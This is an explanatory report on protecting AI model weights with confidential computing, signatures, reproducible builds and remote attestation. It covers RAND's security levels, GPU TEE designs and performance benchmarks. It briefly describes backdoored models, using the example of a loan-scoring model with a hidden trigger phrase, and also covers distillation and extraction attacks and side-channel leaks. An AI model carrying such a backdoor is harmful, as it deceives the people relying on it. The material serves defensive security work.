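# Confidential computing, signed artefacts and reproducible builds for protecting AI models from theft and tampering

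## What needs protecting, and from whom

Confidential computing, signed artefacts and reproducible builds help protect an AI model from being stolen, or from being changed without the owner or user noticing. Confidential computing runs the model inside a part of the computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. A signature lets a recipient check that a model file came from its supposed maker and arrived unaltered. A reproducible build lets a second party rebuild a piece of software and compare the result with the original bit for bit.

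### What there is to steal or alter

A thief mostly wants the model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Weights cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By RAND's estimate, whoever has the weights can generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, for less than half a cent, free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, but may be able to infer it from the weights. A developer cannot recall a leaked model. RAND counts one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time; the press reports it cites concern Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

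A model can also turn a text or an image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items lie close together. A hospital's search tool might turn the note "patient reports chest pain" into several hundred numbers and keep them in a vector store, a database that returns the entries nearest to a query. A doctor who searches for "angina" then finds the note, even though it does not contain that word. Because the numbers encode the note's meaning, they may need as much protection as the note.

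An artefact is any file that people pass along in building or running a model, such as the model's weights, a dataset or a container image (a program packaged with everything it needs to run). A model's supply chain is all the people, systems and artefacts it passes through before it is used. Suppose a bank downloads a free model from a public site, trains it further on records that a contractor has cleaned, and runs it with open-source software on rented machines. The model's maker, the site, the contractor, the volunteers who maintain the software and the owner of the machines all belong to the bank's supply chain. Any of them could slip in something harmful, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The bank's model could assess loan applications soundly for years but approve any that contain a certain odd phrase, which ordinary testing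 would almost never include.

### Secrecy and sameness

Protecting a model's weights involves both confidentiality, which means keeping them secret, and integrity, which means being able to show that they haven't changed. Theft breaches confidentiality, but the owner's copy still works as before. The weights of a model that anyone may download aren't secret, but its users still have good reason to care whether their copy has been altered. A June 2026 policy framework from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes both the unauthorised removal of a model's weights and their malicious modification in its definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). RAND's study covers only theft, not integrity.

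Encryption protects confidentiality, while hashes, signatures, provenance records (verifiable accounts of what an artefact was made from, and how) and reproducible builds protect integrity. Confidential computing is meant to protect both while a model runs, by hiding the data and letting a remote party check which software is handling it. In practice, confidentiality depends on integrity, because an attacker who can alter the program that handles the weights can make it send them out. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep a read-only reference copy of all software that guards the weights and frequently compare the running copies against it.

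None of this shows that a model was sound to begin with. If the maker, or someone who gained access to the training data, planted a backdoor before the model was signed, the signature will still be valid.

### The cryptography

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint from any file, even a terabyte of model weights. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Hashing needs no key and does not conceal the file's contents. It only shows whether a file is the same one that was hashed earlier. The earlier hash has to come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed next to it too.

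Symmetric encryption scrambles a file with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. It is fast enough to encrypt terabytes, but the two parties must first find a way to share the key and then keep it safe. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key in advance. Each party makes a pair of mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read. That message is often a symmetric key, which the two parties then use to encrypt the bulk of their data.

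The same kind of pair makes a digital signature possible. The maker of a model hashes the file and computes a value from the hash and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the value fits this file and this key. If it fits, the file has not changed since the signing, and whoever signed it held the private key. (Whether that was the rightful holder, or a thief who had got hold of the key, the arithmetic cannot tell.)

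Someone checking a signature also needs to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a signed statement that a given key belongs to a given company, website or chip. The issuer signs it with its own key, which may need another certificate, and so on up to a root key that the checker already trusts, for example because it came with the web browser or because the chip's manufacturer published it. Together these certificates form a certificate chain, and a single careless or dishonest issuer anywhere along it can make the result unreliable.

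Public-key methods rest on mathematical problems that nobody has known how to solve in a reasonable time. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, although a joint statement with other officials described the risk as not immediate and widespread. Because the discoveries are unspecified, outsiders cannot work out how they would affect signatures on models. Somebody who copies an encrypted weight file today could keep it in case the encryption can later be broken, though the model would be old by then.

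### The gap while a model runs

Encryption protects weights on a disk ("at rest") and on a network ("in transit"), and RAND calls for both by the second-lowest of its security levels. But to run the model, a server has to fetch the key, decrypt the weights and load them into memory, mostly the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The weights stay there unencrypted, because an ordinary chip needs the actual numbers to multiply with them, and needs them again for every token. A busy service may run around the clock for months, and throughout that time anyone who controls the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) can read the weights. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to read them.

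Confidential computing is meant to close this gap, usually with a trusted execution environment (TEE). RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes a TEE as an isolated part of the computer that encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when the computation needs it.

### The possible attackers

Outside criminals get in through stolen passwords, phishing emails and unpatched software. RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories, and some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

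Malicious employees already have passwords, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed on the remedy. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. Suppliers' employees are also insiders. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, recounts that in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. They could reach several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but did not obtain any weights.

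The cloud operator owns the machines that hold the unencrypted weights. Its administrators control the hypervisor, and its technicians can open the case. A developer who rents those machines has to trust all of these people, and is also exposed to anyone who has broken into the operator's systems. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service cannot meet the storage requirements of its fourth security level, which include at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

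The developer may also need to protect the model from a customer who hosts it. A ministry that is not allowed to send its files outside, for example, may want to run the model on its own premises. The ministry then has files to keep from the developer, which in turn has weights to keep from the ministry. But those weights are on the ministry's hardware, which the ministry has unlimited time to take apart. Without protections built into the chip, the developer has little to rely on except the contract.

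A state can combine methods such as stockpiling software flaws that no vendor knows of, getting an agent hired, and tampering with equipment before delivery. RAND cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Its analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that protection will be significantly harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations at home.

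### RAND's five levels

RAND turned a similar ranking of attackers into a scale of defences, drawing on interviews with about thirty experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Best-effort encryption, access control |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Keys in a management system, no transport over unencrypted channels |
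| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

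The claims are weaker towards the top of the scale. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since provided a first draft of detailed requirements. When it announced the study, RAND (2024) illustrated the gap between the weakest and strongest attackers. An amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

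There was "overwhelming agreement" among RAND's experts that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, though they disagreed about much else at the upper security levels. RAND nonetheless called it "not production-ready" in mid-2024 and attached three conditions. The TEE must withstand physical attack, which the GPU versions of the time did not. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must also run only signed, previously audited code that outputs only the model's response.

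### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3. Reuters, in an account carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the report and got no immediate reply from either company. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security practices. She said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against a state such as China requires.

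This is weak evidence for an exact grade. RAND calls it difficult and even controversial to judge which real systems meet which level, and its experts disagreed slightly about where level 3 should lie, so "at" and "just below" may mean the same thing. The broader claim, that neither company could hold off a capable state, is much better supported, at least for Anthropic, because Anthropic says so. Its ASL-3 standard, which is on a different scale from RAND's level 3, is aimed at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that the standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of undisclosed flaws, and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets the higher standard. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so this admission also fits Rosen's "not even fully", if Anthropic and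 RAND mean the same kind of insider.

Anthropic's report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on outgoing bandwidth, but the caveats on six of them are redacted. The list as rud.is gives it does not include confidential computing, though the company may still use it somewhere. OpenAI told the Financial Times more generally that the security of its models is a basic priority and that it protects them in many layers, according to *OpenAI και Anthropic* from the Greek outlet Newsit. None of these press accounts reports that anyone has stolen weights from either company. Rosen expects that a higher level of security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to them, which could slow model development.

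### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The copy has different weights and may have only part of the original's ability. RAND lists distillation among its attack routes, along with model extraction, in which the attacker tries to recover the weights themselves from the answers.

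None of the measures against theft and tampering stops distillation, which copies a model by training another one on its responses. RAND's third condition for a TEE is that only the model's response may come out, but the response is what the distiller needs. Distillation can therefore continue while the weights stay encrypted and all the signatures are valid.

Distillation appears to happen on a large scale. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic has accused laboratories including Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

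To defend against distillation, Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text that the main model writes between tool calls. It tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models improved clearly less at coding and hacking than they would have without the defences, rud.is reports, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as distillation and other ways of getting at a model's abilities become more expensive.

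## How processors and GPUs isolate a running model

Stealing a model's weights, rather than imitating the model through its answers, requires reading them somewhere, and on an ordinary server the easiest place is memory. Hardware isolation blocks access to most of that memory, but how much remains exposed depends on the generation of the chip.

For example, a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. The file starts on a disk, encrypted with a key the developer controls. A confidential virtual machine (CVM), which runs entirely inside a TEE, reads the file. After proving what software it runs, the CVM receives the key and decrypts the weights into its own memory. It then sends them to a GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. If several GPUs share the model, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster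 connection between GPUs.

| Place | State of the data | Who could read it there |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and storage network | Encrypted with the developer's key | Holders of the key |
| Memory of the CVM | Encrypted by the processor | Software and administrators inside the CVM |
| The processor's own caches and registers | In the clear | The same people, and anyone able to probe the inside of the chip |
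| Shared buffer and PCIe | Encrypted with a session key | The CVM and the GPU |
| GPU memory on Hopper | In the clear, behind access controls | Programs that the CVM runs on the GPU, and anyone able to open the GPU's package |
| NVLink on Hopper, eight GPUs | In the clear | The GPUs, and anyone able to tap the link |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Encrypted | The GPUs |

### One program or a whole virtual machine

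Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single program, called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's data on its way to memory, checks on its return that nobody has altered it, and prevents all other software, including the operating system, from accessing it. But an enclave needs the operating system for tasks such as reading a file. Each switch to unprotected code makes the processor save the enclave's state and invalidate its caches, which takes time (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference*). The enclave's working memory also has a fixed maximum size. If the model exceeds it, the processor has to move pages in and out and verify them.

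Programmers originally had to divide their programs by hand into a protected and an unprotected part. They can now use Gramine, a thin layer that runs inside the enclave and intercepts the program's requests to the operating system. A short configuration file specifies the size of the enclave, the program to start, the files to trust and where to fetch the decryption keys. Gramine can run unmodified programs, but Chrapek and colleagues found that requests it only partly supports can slow a complex program down considerably.

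Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Model-serving software runs in this confidential virtual machine (CVM) as it would anywhere else, which is the main reason TDX and SEV-SNP have become the usual base for confidential AI. Each CVM has its own temporary encryption key. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts everything the CVM writes to memory and decrypts it when the CVM reads it back. The hypervisor never holds the key, so a memory dump gives it only ciphertext. However, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and attackers have learned to exploit this.

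Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from tampering with memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory to the virtual machines, so it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old copy of one without detection. The processor therefore also checks who owns each page. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of physical memory and the address at which it should appear to that machine, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's pages. In TDX, an Intel-signed software module controls the mapping, and the hypervisor must go through it to add or remove a page. AMD's older version, plain SEV, lacks the ownership check. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) accepts SEV for use with a confidential GPU but recommends SEV-SNP because it protects against attacks on memory integrity.

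Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) brings the same approach to Arm processors. Arm calls the protected virtual machines "realms", and on each memory access the hardware checks whether the page belongs to a realm or to the ordinary system. Chrapek and colleagues left Arm out of their tests because the large cloud companies did not widely offer it.

A CVM is convenient, but the owner has to trust more software. With SGX the owner has to trust the program and a thin layer around it, whereas with TDX the owner has to trust an entire operating system and every service that runs on it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Many companies manage their cloud programs with Kubernetes, and a Kubernetes administrator can use a single command to open a command line inside a CVM as its most privileged user. Memory encryption still works, but it doesn't protect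 against an administrator who has access from inside the virtual machine. EnclaveX therefore releases the decryption keys to one verified application rather than to the whole virtual machine, and switches off the guest operating system features that would let an administrator dump the application's memory.

### What the host still controls

The host controls when a CVM runs, how much memory it gets and whether its devices work, and it can also shut the CVM down. None of these technologies can guarantee availability, because whoever has physical control of the machine can cut its power.

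All disk and network traffic still passes through the host. Devices cannot reach a CVM's private memory, so the CVM encrypts outgoing data and places it in a shared area, where the device picks it up. The owner has to set up this encryption, for example with full-disk encryption in the guest operating system. Otherwise, the host can read the disk even though the CVM's memory is well protected. TDX does not encrypt this data automatically, but Gramine does so for an SGX enclave.

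### Starting a GPU in confidential mode

Large models run on GPUs, which confidential computing long treated as untrusted devices. NVIDIA added support for confidential computing in its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and has continued it in Blackwell and Rubin. The GPU still needs a processor with TDX or SEV, because the CVM holds the weights first and then controls the GPU.

NVIDIA publishes few details of the design. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how the H100 does it from patents, talks, the open-source part of the driver and their own experiments, and they mark some steps as informed guesses. The sequence is roughly this:

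1. An administrator sets the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset.
2. Several small security processors on the GPU start one after another. Each piece of firmware has to carry a valid NVIDIA signature before it may run.
3. A firewall closes. It hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host and blocks the host from a protected region, which can take up about 90 per cent of the GPU's memory.
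4. The driver inside the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret. From it they derive separate keys for commands, data transfers and error reports, 44 in all on an H100.
5. The CVM checks the GPU's attestation report, and only then lets programs run on it.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which the host normally sees the control registers, four bytes at a time. On an H100 in normal mode, about 8 per cent of the reads returned a value. In confidential mode, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 locations still had readable values. NVIDIA does not document these locations, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them matters. They ask NVIDIA to explain why the locations need to stay open.

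When one customer gives up a GPU and another receives it, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. Otherwise the host could detach a GPU that still held the weights and attach it to its own virtual machine.

### Crossing from the processor to the GPU

The CVM and the GPU cannot access each other's protected memory, so the weights pass between them through a "bounce buffer" in ordinary shared memory. The driver takes a chunk of the weights from the CVM's private memory, encrypts it with one of the session keys and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU fetches it over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its protected region. The results come back the same way.

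The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches a tag to each message, and the tag no longer matches if anyone changes a bit of the message. Both sides also keep a running count of messages and mix it into the encryption. If an attacker records a message and sends it again later, decryption fails because the count has changed.

The host can observe all this traffic but can't read its contents, though some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, from which an observer can sometimes infer the type of command. They also timed 4,394 small data transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer can infer something about a transfer's size from its timing. Neither leak reveals weights. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommend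 encrypting the headers and disguising the timing.

A newer method, based on the TDISP and IDE standards, would eliminate the bounce buffer. The processor would admit the GPU to the CVM as a trusted device, and the hardware at both ends of the PCIe link would encrypt the traffic directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur list the standards as an option for Blackwell with a compatible processor and suitable software, but elsewhere in the same white paper they describe them as coming "in the future". In 2026, Schambach and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA did not yet support them.

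### Whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in its main memory. This memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA protects it only with the firewall. To get around the firewall, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the tiny connections inside while keeping the GPU working. NVIDIA excludes this from the attacks that confidential mode is meant to stop. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later version of the H100 study, that such an attempt would very likely destroy the chip.

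This assumption seems fair for a developer who rents GPUs from a cloud company and worries about a dishonest technician. It is much less safe for a developer whose weights run for years on a foreign ministry's premises, because a capable state can afford to ruin a few GPUs while it learns how to open one.

Whether Blackwell encrypts this memory is harder to establish. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does, but no cloud company offered them one in confidential mode to test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but Asad and Grunseid studied speed and say they did not audit any security property. NVIDIA's white paper states clearly that Blackwell encrypts NVLink but makes no such statement about the memory in the package. NVIDIA's release notes say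 Blackwell encrypts traffic to "external video memory DRAM" when a CVM uses a single GPU. "External" suggests memory chips mounted beside the GPU, as on a workstation card, so this probably does not describe the B200, whose memory is inside the package.

Speed measurements also do not establish whether the memory in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs is encrypted. Chrapek and colleagues expected memory encryption to slow Blackwell noticeably, because it had been a major source of slowdown on ordinary processors. Asad and Grunseid found no slowdown in the calculations or memory of the B200, a Blackwell GPU. The memory may be unencrypted, or NVIDIA's encryption may be too fast to cause a measurable slowdown. A cautious developer would assume the memory is unencrypted.

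NVIDIA promises on its product page that Rubin, the newest generation, will protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". That wording could describe either encryption or access control. Hopper still fails RAND's condition that a TEE must withstand physical attack, and there is too little public evidence to say that Blackwell or Rubin meets it.

### Links between GPUs

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single confidential virtual machine (CVM). Traffic between the processor and the GPUs is encrypted, but traffic between GPUs over NVLink is not. No one else's software can access the NVLink traffic, since no other customer has a GPU in that server, but someone with physical access to the link might be able to.

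NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says its Rubin platform extends protection from a single server to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The company also advertises a version without virtual machines, for AI labs that run the whole machine themselves and want to deny its supplier access.

### The cost on ordinary processors

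Cryptographers know how to compute directly on encrypted numbers, which would avoid most of these difficulties. However, Chrapek and colleagues estimate that this takes up to 10,000 times the normal time and memory, which rules it out for language models. A TEE's overhead is usually small enough to be measured in percent.

They measured it on processors first, with support and hardware from Intel. Their main test machine had two 32-core Intel Xeon processors and ran Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. With one processor in use, throughput fell by about 5 to 6 per cent under SGX and by about 6 to 11 per cent under TDX. Part of the TDX slowdown came from running in a virtual machine, since even an unprotected one was 2 to 5 per cent slower than the bare machine.

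Using both processors raised the overhead to 12 to 24 per cent for TDX and as much as 230 per cent for SGX. Some of this came from encrypting data that moved between the processors, but the larger problem was in the software. Each processor has its own nearby memory, and SGX and TDX did not properly support keeping data close to the processor that uses it. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 needed the memory of both processors, and under TDX it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than an average person reads.

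Ordinary processors can protect a small model with tolerable overhead, and can even be cheaper than GPUs. At Google Cloud's prices at the time, Llama 2 7B cost up to twice as much per token on a confidential H100 as on a TDX processor when the server handled few requests at once. The difference disappeared at about 128 simultaneous requests. Chrapek and colleagues also ran a complete document search, including the database, inside TDX and found it 6 to 7 per cent slower than outside it.

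### Why small batches suffer most

On a GPU, the protection slows a model mainly by delaying each piece of work, and the delay barely depends on the size of the piece. The processor starts each piece with a command called a launch, and producing the next token can take nearly two hundred launches. Asad and Grunseid found that a launch on a B200 took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 with it off. The protected launch takes longer because the command has to cross an encrypted channel.

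A server usually collects several requests into a batch and produces the next token for all of them in one step. If a step takes a time *t* without protection and the extra delays add up to *d*, the share of throughput lost is

*d* / (*t* + *d*).

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a step needs 200 launches and each takes 12 microseconds longer, so *d* is 2.4 milliseconds. With a single request, the step might have taken 4 milliseconds. It now takes 6.4, so the server loses 2.4/6.4, or 38 per cent, of its throughput. With 64 requests, the step needs the same number of launches, but the GPU has more to calculate in each, so the step might have taken 20 milliseconds. The loss is then 2.4/22.4, or 11 per cent.

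The obvious remedy is to launch less often. A CUDA graph, a feature of NVIDIA's software, does this by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it with one command. If this cut the 200 launches in the example to five, *d* would shrink to 0.06 milliseconds and even the single request would lose only about 1.5 per cent. In Asad and Grunseid's test program, which imitated a small language model with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

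Asad and Grunseid's estimate of the overhead, 12 microseconds per launch, is better treated as a lower bound. They treat it that way at one point, but they also claim that it predicts the slowdown of a real server very closely. Their test program lost about 3.7 milliseconds over 181 launches, or about 20 microseconds per launch, and they measured 31 microseconds per launch in an eight-GPU set-up.

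Another delay remains even with graphs. A well-tuned server normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy. With the standard version of SGLang, a widely used serving program, Asad and Grunseid saw a small model lose 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput. The GPU also drew less power, 543 watts instead of 687 at 64 simultaneous requests, because it spent more time idle. A software patch that moves the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all of the throughput loss.

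### What the GPU benchmarks found

Researchers have published benchmarks of Hopper's confidential mode since 2024, and the newer ones below show how much results still vary. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B with the serving program vLLM on an H100 rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in an eight-bit number format on an H200 with TDX, using NVIDIA's serving software and prompts and answers of 128 tokens. In 2026, NVIDIA published its own figures for Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights, running on a server with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and TDX.

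| Source | GPU and model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, Llama 2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0–62.8%, as reported |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3 8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5 72B, patched software | Usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| NVIDIA (the vendor) | B300 server, Qwen3.5 397B, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |

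Schambach and colleagues write that they reproduced results similar to those for the H100. The loss does shrink as batches grow, as it did on the H100, but it is several times larger. Their figures are also not quite consistent. They report that the time between tokens rose by 35 to 74 per cent, but a 74 per cent rise would reduce throughput by about 43 per cent, not 63. The true loss was probably between a quarter and 43 per cent.

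That is close to what Asad and Grunseid measured with unpatched software, so the serving software may well explain much of the gap. The compact number format probably adds to the gap, because it shortens each step and a fixed delay then takes up a larger share of the time. But nobody has run both set-ups side by side, and the H100 study reports its low figures without mentioning any special patches.

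(EnclaveX itself, the layer that Schambach and colleagues add on top of the CVM, cost nothing measurable. Attesting the CVM, the GPU and the application took about 1.2 seconds altogether, with the verifying software on the same machine, and normally happens once at start-up.)

NVIDIA says confidential mode reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen test settings in its table reach 98 per cent. The lowest result is 92.5 per cent, which is still good. NVIDIA also announces results for the time until the first token appears, the delay users notice most, but its table does not include them. The figures depend on recent changes to SGLang and a related library, so a company that installs an older version will probably lose more performance.

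Asad and Grunseid's low figures also depend on patched software. They work at Confidential.ai, which appears from its name to have an interest in the outcome, but they publish the bad results beside the good ones. Their comparison is also the most careful of these, with the same machine, disks and GPUs in every pair of runs.

Loading the weights is slower too. For bulk transfers to a B200 with protection, Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 gigabytes per second in one place and about 10 in another, compared with 51.6 without it. The 140-gigabyte file mentioned earlier would therefore take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about three. This hardly matters for a server that then runs for weeks, but slower transfers matter a good deal if the model does not fit into GPU memory and the server keeps fetching parts of it from the processor.

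NVIDIA's operations guide warns that with older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, the host needs twice as much memory as the virtual machines are allowed to use. It also recommends a recent version of the encryption library OpenSSL, because recent versions make better use of the processor.

### Several GPUs and training

With several GPUs, encrypted NVLink becomes the main source of slowdown. Asad and Grunseid measured how fast B200s combine their partial results, which the GPUs must do constantly when each layer of a model is split between them. Encryption cut the speed from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They report this as a 10 per cent loss, but it is actually 16 per cent.

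How much speed a server loses depends on how much of its time goes into such exchanges. On eight B200s, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights (a design that uses only some of the weights for each token) lost about 3 per cent, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. On four GPUs it lost 1.5 per cent and still ran at 94 per cent of the eight-GPU speed. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14 per cent, because the GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short.

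Asad and Grunseid recommend dividing a model so that its GPUs exchange less data, for example by giving each GPU whole "experts" instead of a slice of every layer. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a model with its attention layers split across GPUs lost 14.5 per cent, and one without such a split lost 1.9 per cent. The two runs also used different models and different numbers of GPUs (four in one, eight in the other), although Asad and Grunseid present the way of dividing the model as the only difference. Their advice is therefore plausible but unproven.

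Training exchanges even more data. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of about 40 billion weights on eight B200s:

| Model and number format | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, confidential | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
| Dense, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

Their summary puts the training overhead at 10 to 13 per cent, excluding the 8-bit run. They advise against using the 8-bit format in confidential mode. On this machine, it was the slower format even without protection.

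All of these training runs fitted into one server, but training a leading model takes many servers, and confidential mode slows the connections between them. Data centres normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the processor and the bounce buffers at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential cloud machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones. Asad and Grunseid expect the same obstacle on Blackwell, but they measured neither this nor the start-up time of a confidential machine. NVIDIA promises near-unencrypted performance for Rubin's 72-GPU cabinets on its product page but gives no measurements.

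## How a machine proves what it runs before it receives the weights

A CVM keeps the host out of its memory, but the host chooses what software to load into the CVM. A dishonest operator could start a CVM containing a program that copies the weights to a disk, and the processor would encrypt that program's memory like any other's. The developer therefore needs to know what software is in the CVM before handing over the key to the weights. Remote attestation lets the developer check this. The hardware signs a statement identifying itself and the software loaded into the CVM, and the developer verifies the statement.

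### Measuring the software

A measurement is a hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. A machine starts in stages. The firmware starts the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts the program that serves the model. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it and adds the result to a register, a small protected store that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend the register by this rule:

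new value = hash(old value joined with hash of component)

Suppose the register starts at zero. After the firmware, the kernel and the serving program, it holds

*r*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *H*(firmware)), *r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *H*(kernel)), *r*₃ = *H*(*r*₂ ‖ *H*(program)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined with". If someone alters one byte of the kernel, *r*₂ changes and so does *r*₃, even if the altered kernel goes on to load the approved program. The altered kernel cannot erase its own trace either, because the firmware hashed it before it ran. To bring the register back to the approved value, it would have to find an input with exactly the right hash, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

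Hashing an operating system's thousands of files at every start would be slow. A common shortcut is to put one hash of the whole system disk into the start-up settings, which the machine measures along with the kernel. The kernel then checks each piece of the disk against that hash when reading it.

The first measurement has to come from something the host cannot alter. In Intel's TDX, the Intel-signed module that manages the CVMs measures each one's initial contents while the host creates it.

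### The challenge and the signed report

The developer, or a service acting for it, first sends the machine a nonce, a random number that has never been used before. The machine must include the nonce in its report. Otherwise, an operator could save a good report, replace the software and then send the saved report again.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes how a TDX machine produces the report. The software in the CVM passes the nonce to the TDX module. The processor combines the nonce with the measurements and attaches a tag computed with a secret key inside the chip. A remote party does not have that key and cannot check the tag, so the report goes to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave on the same machine. The quoting enclave checks the tag and signs the report with a private key that never leaves the enclave. The untrusted host carries the report to the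 enclave, but if the host changes anything, the tag no longer matches.

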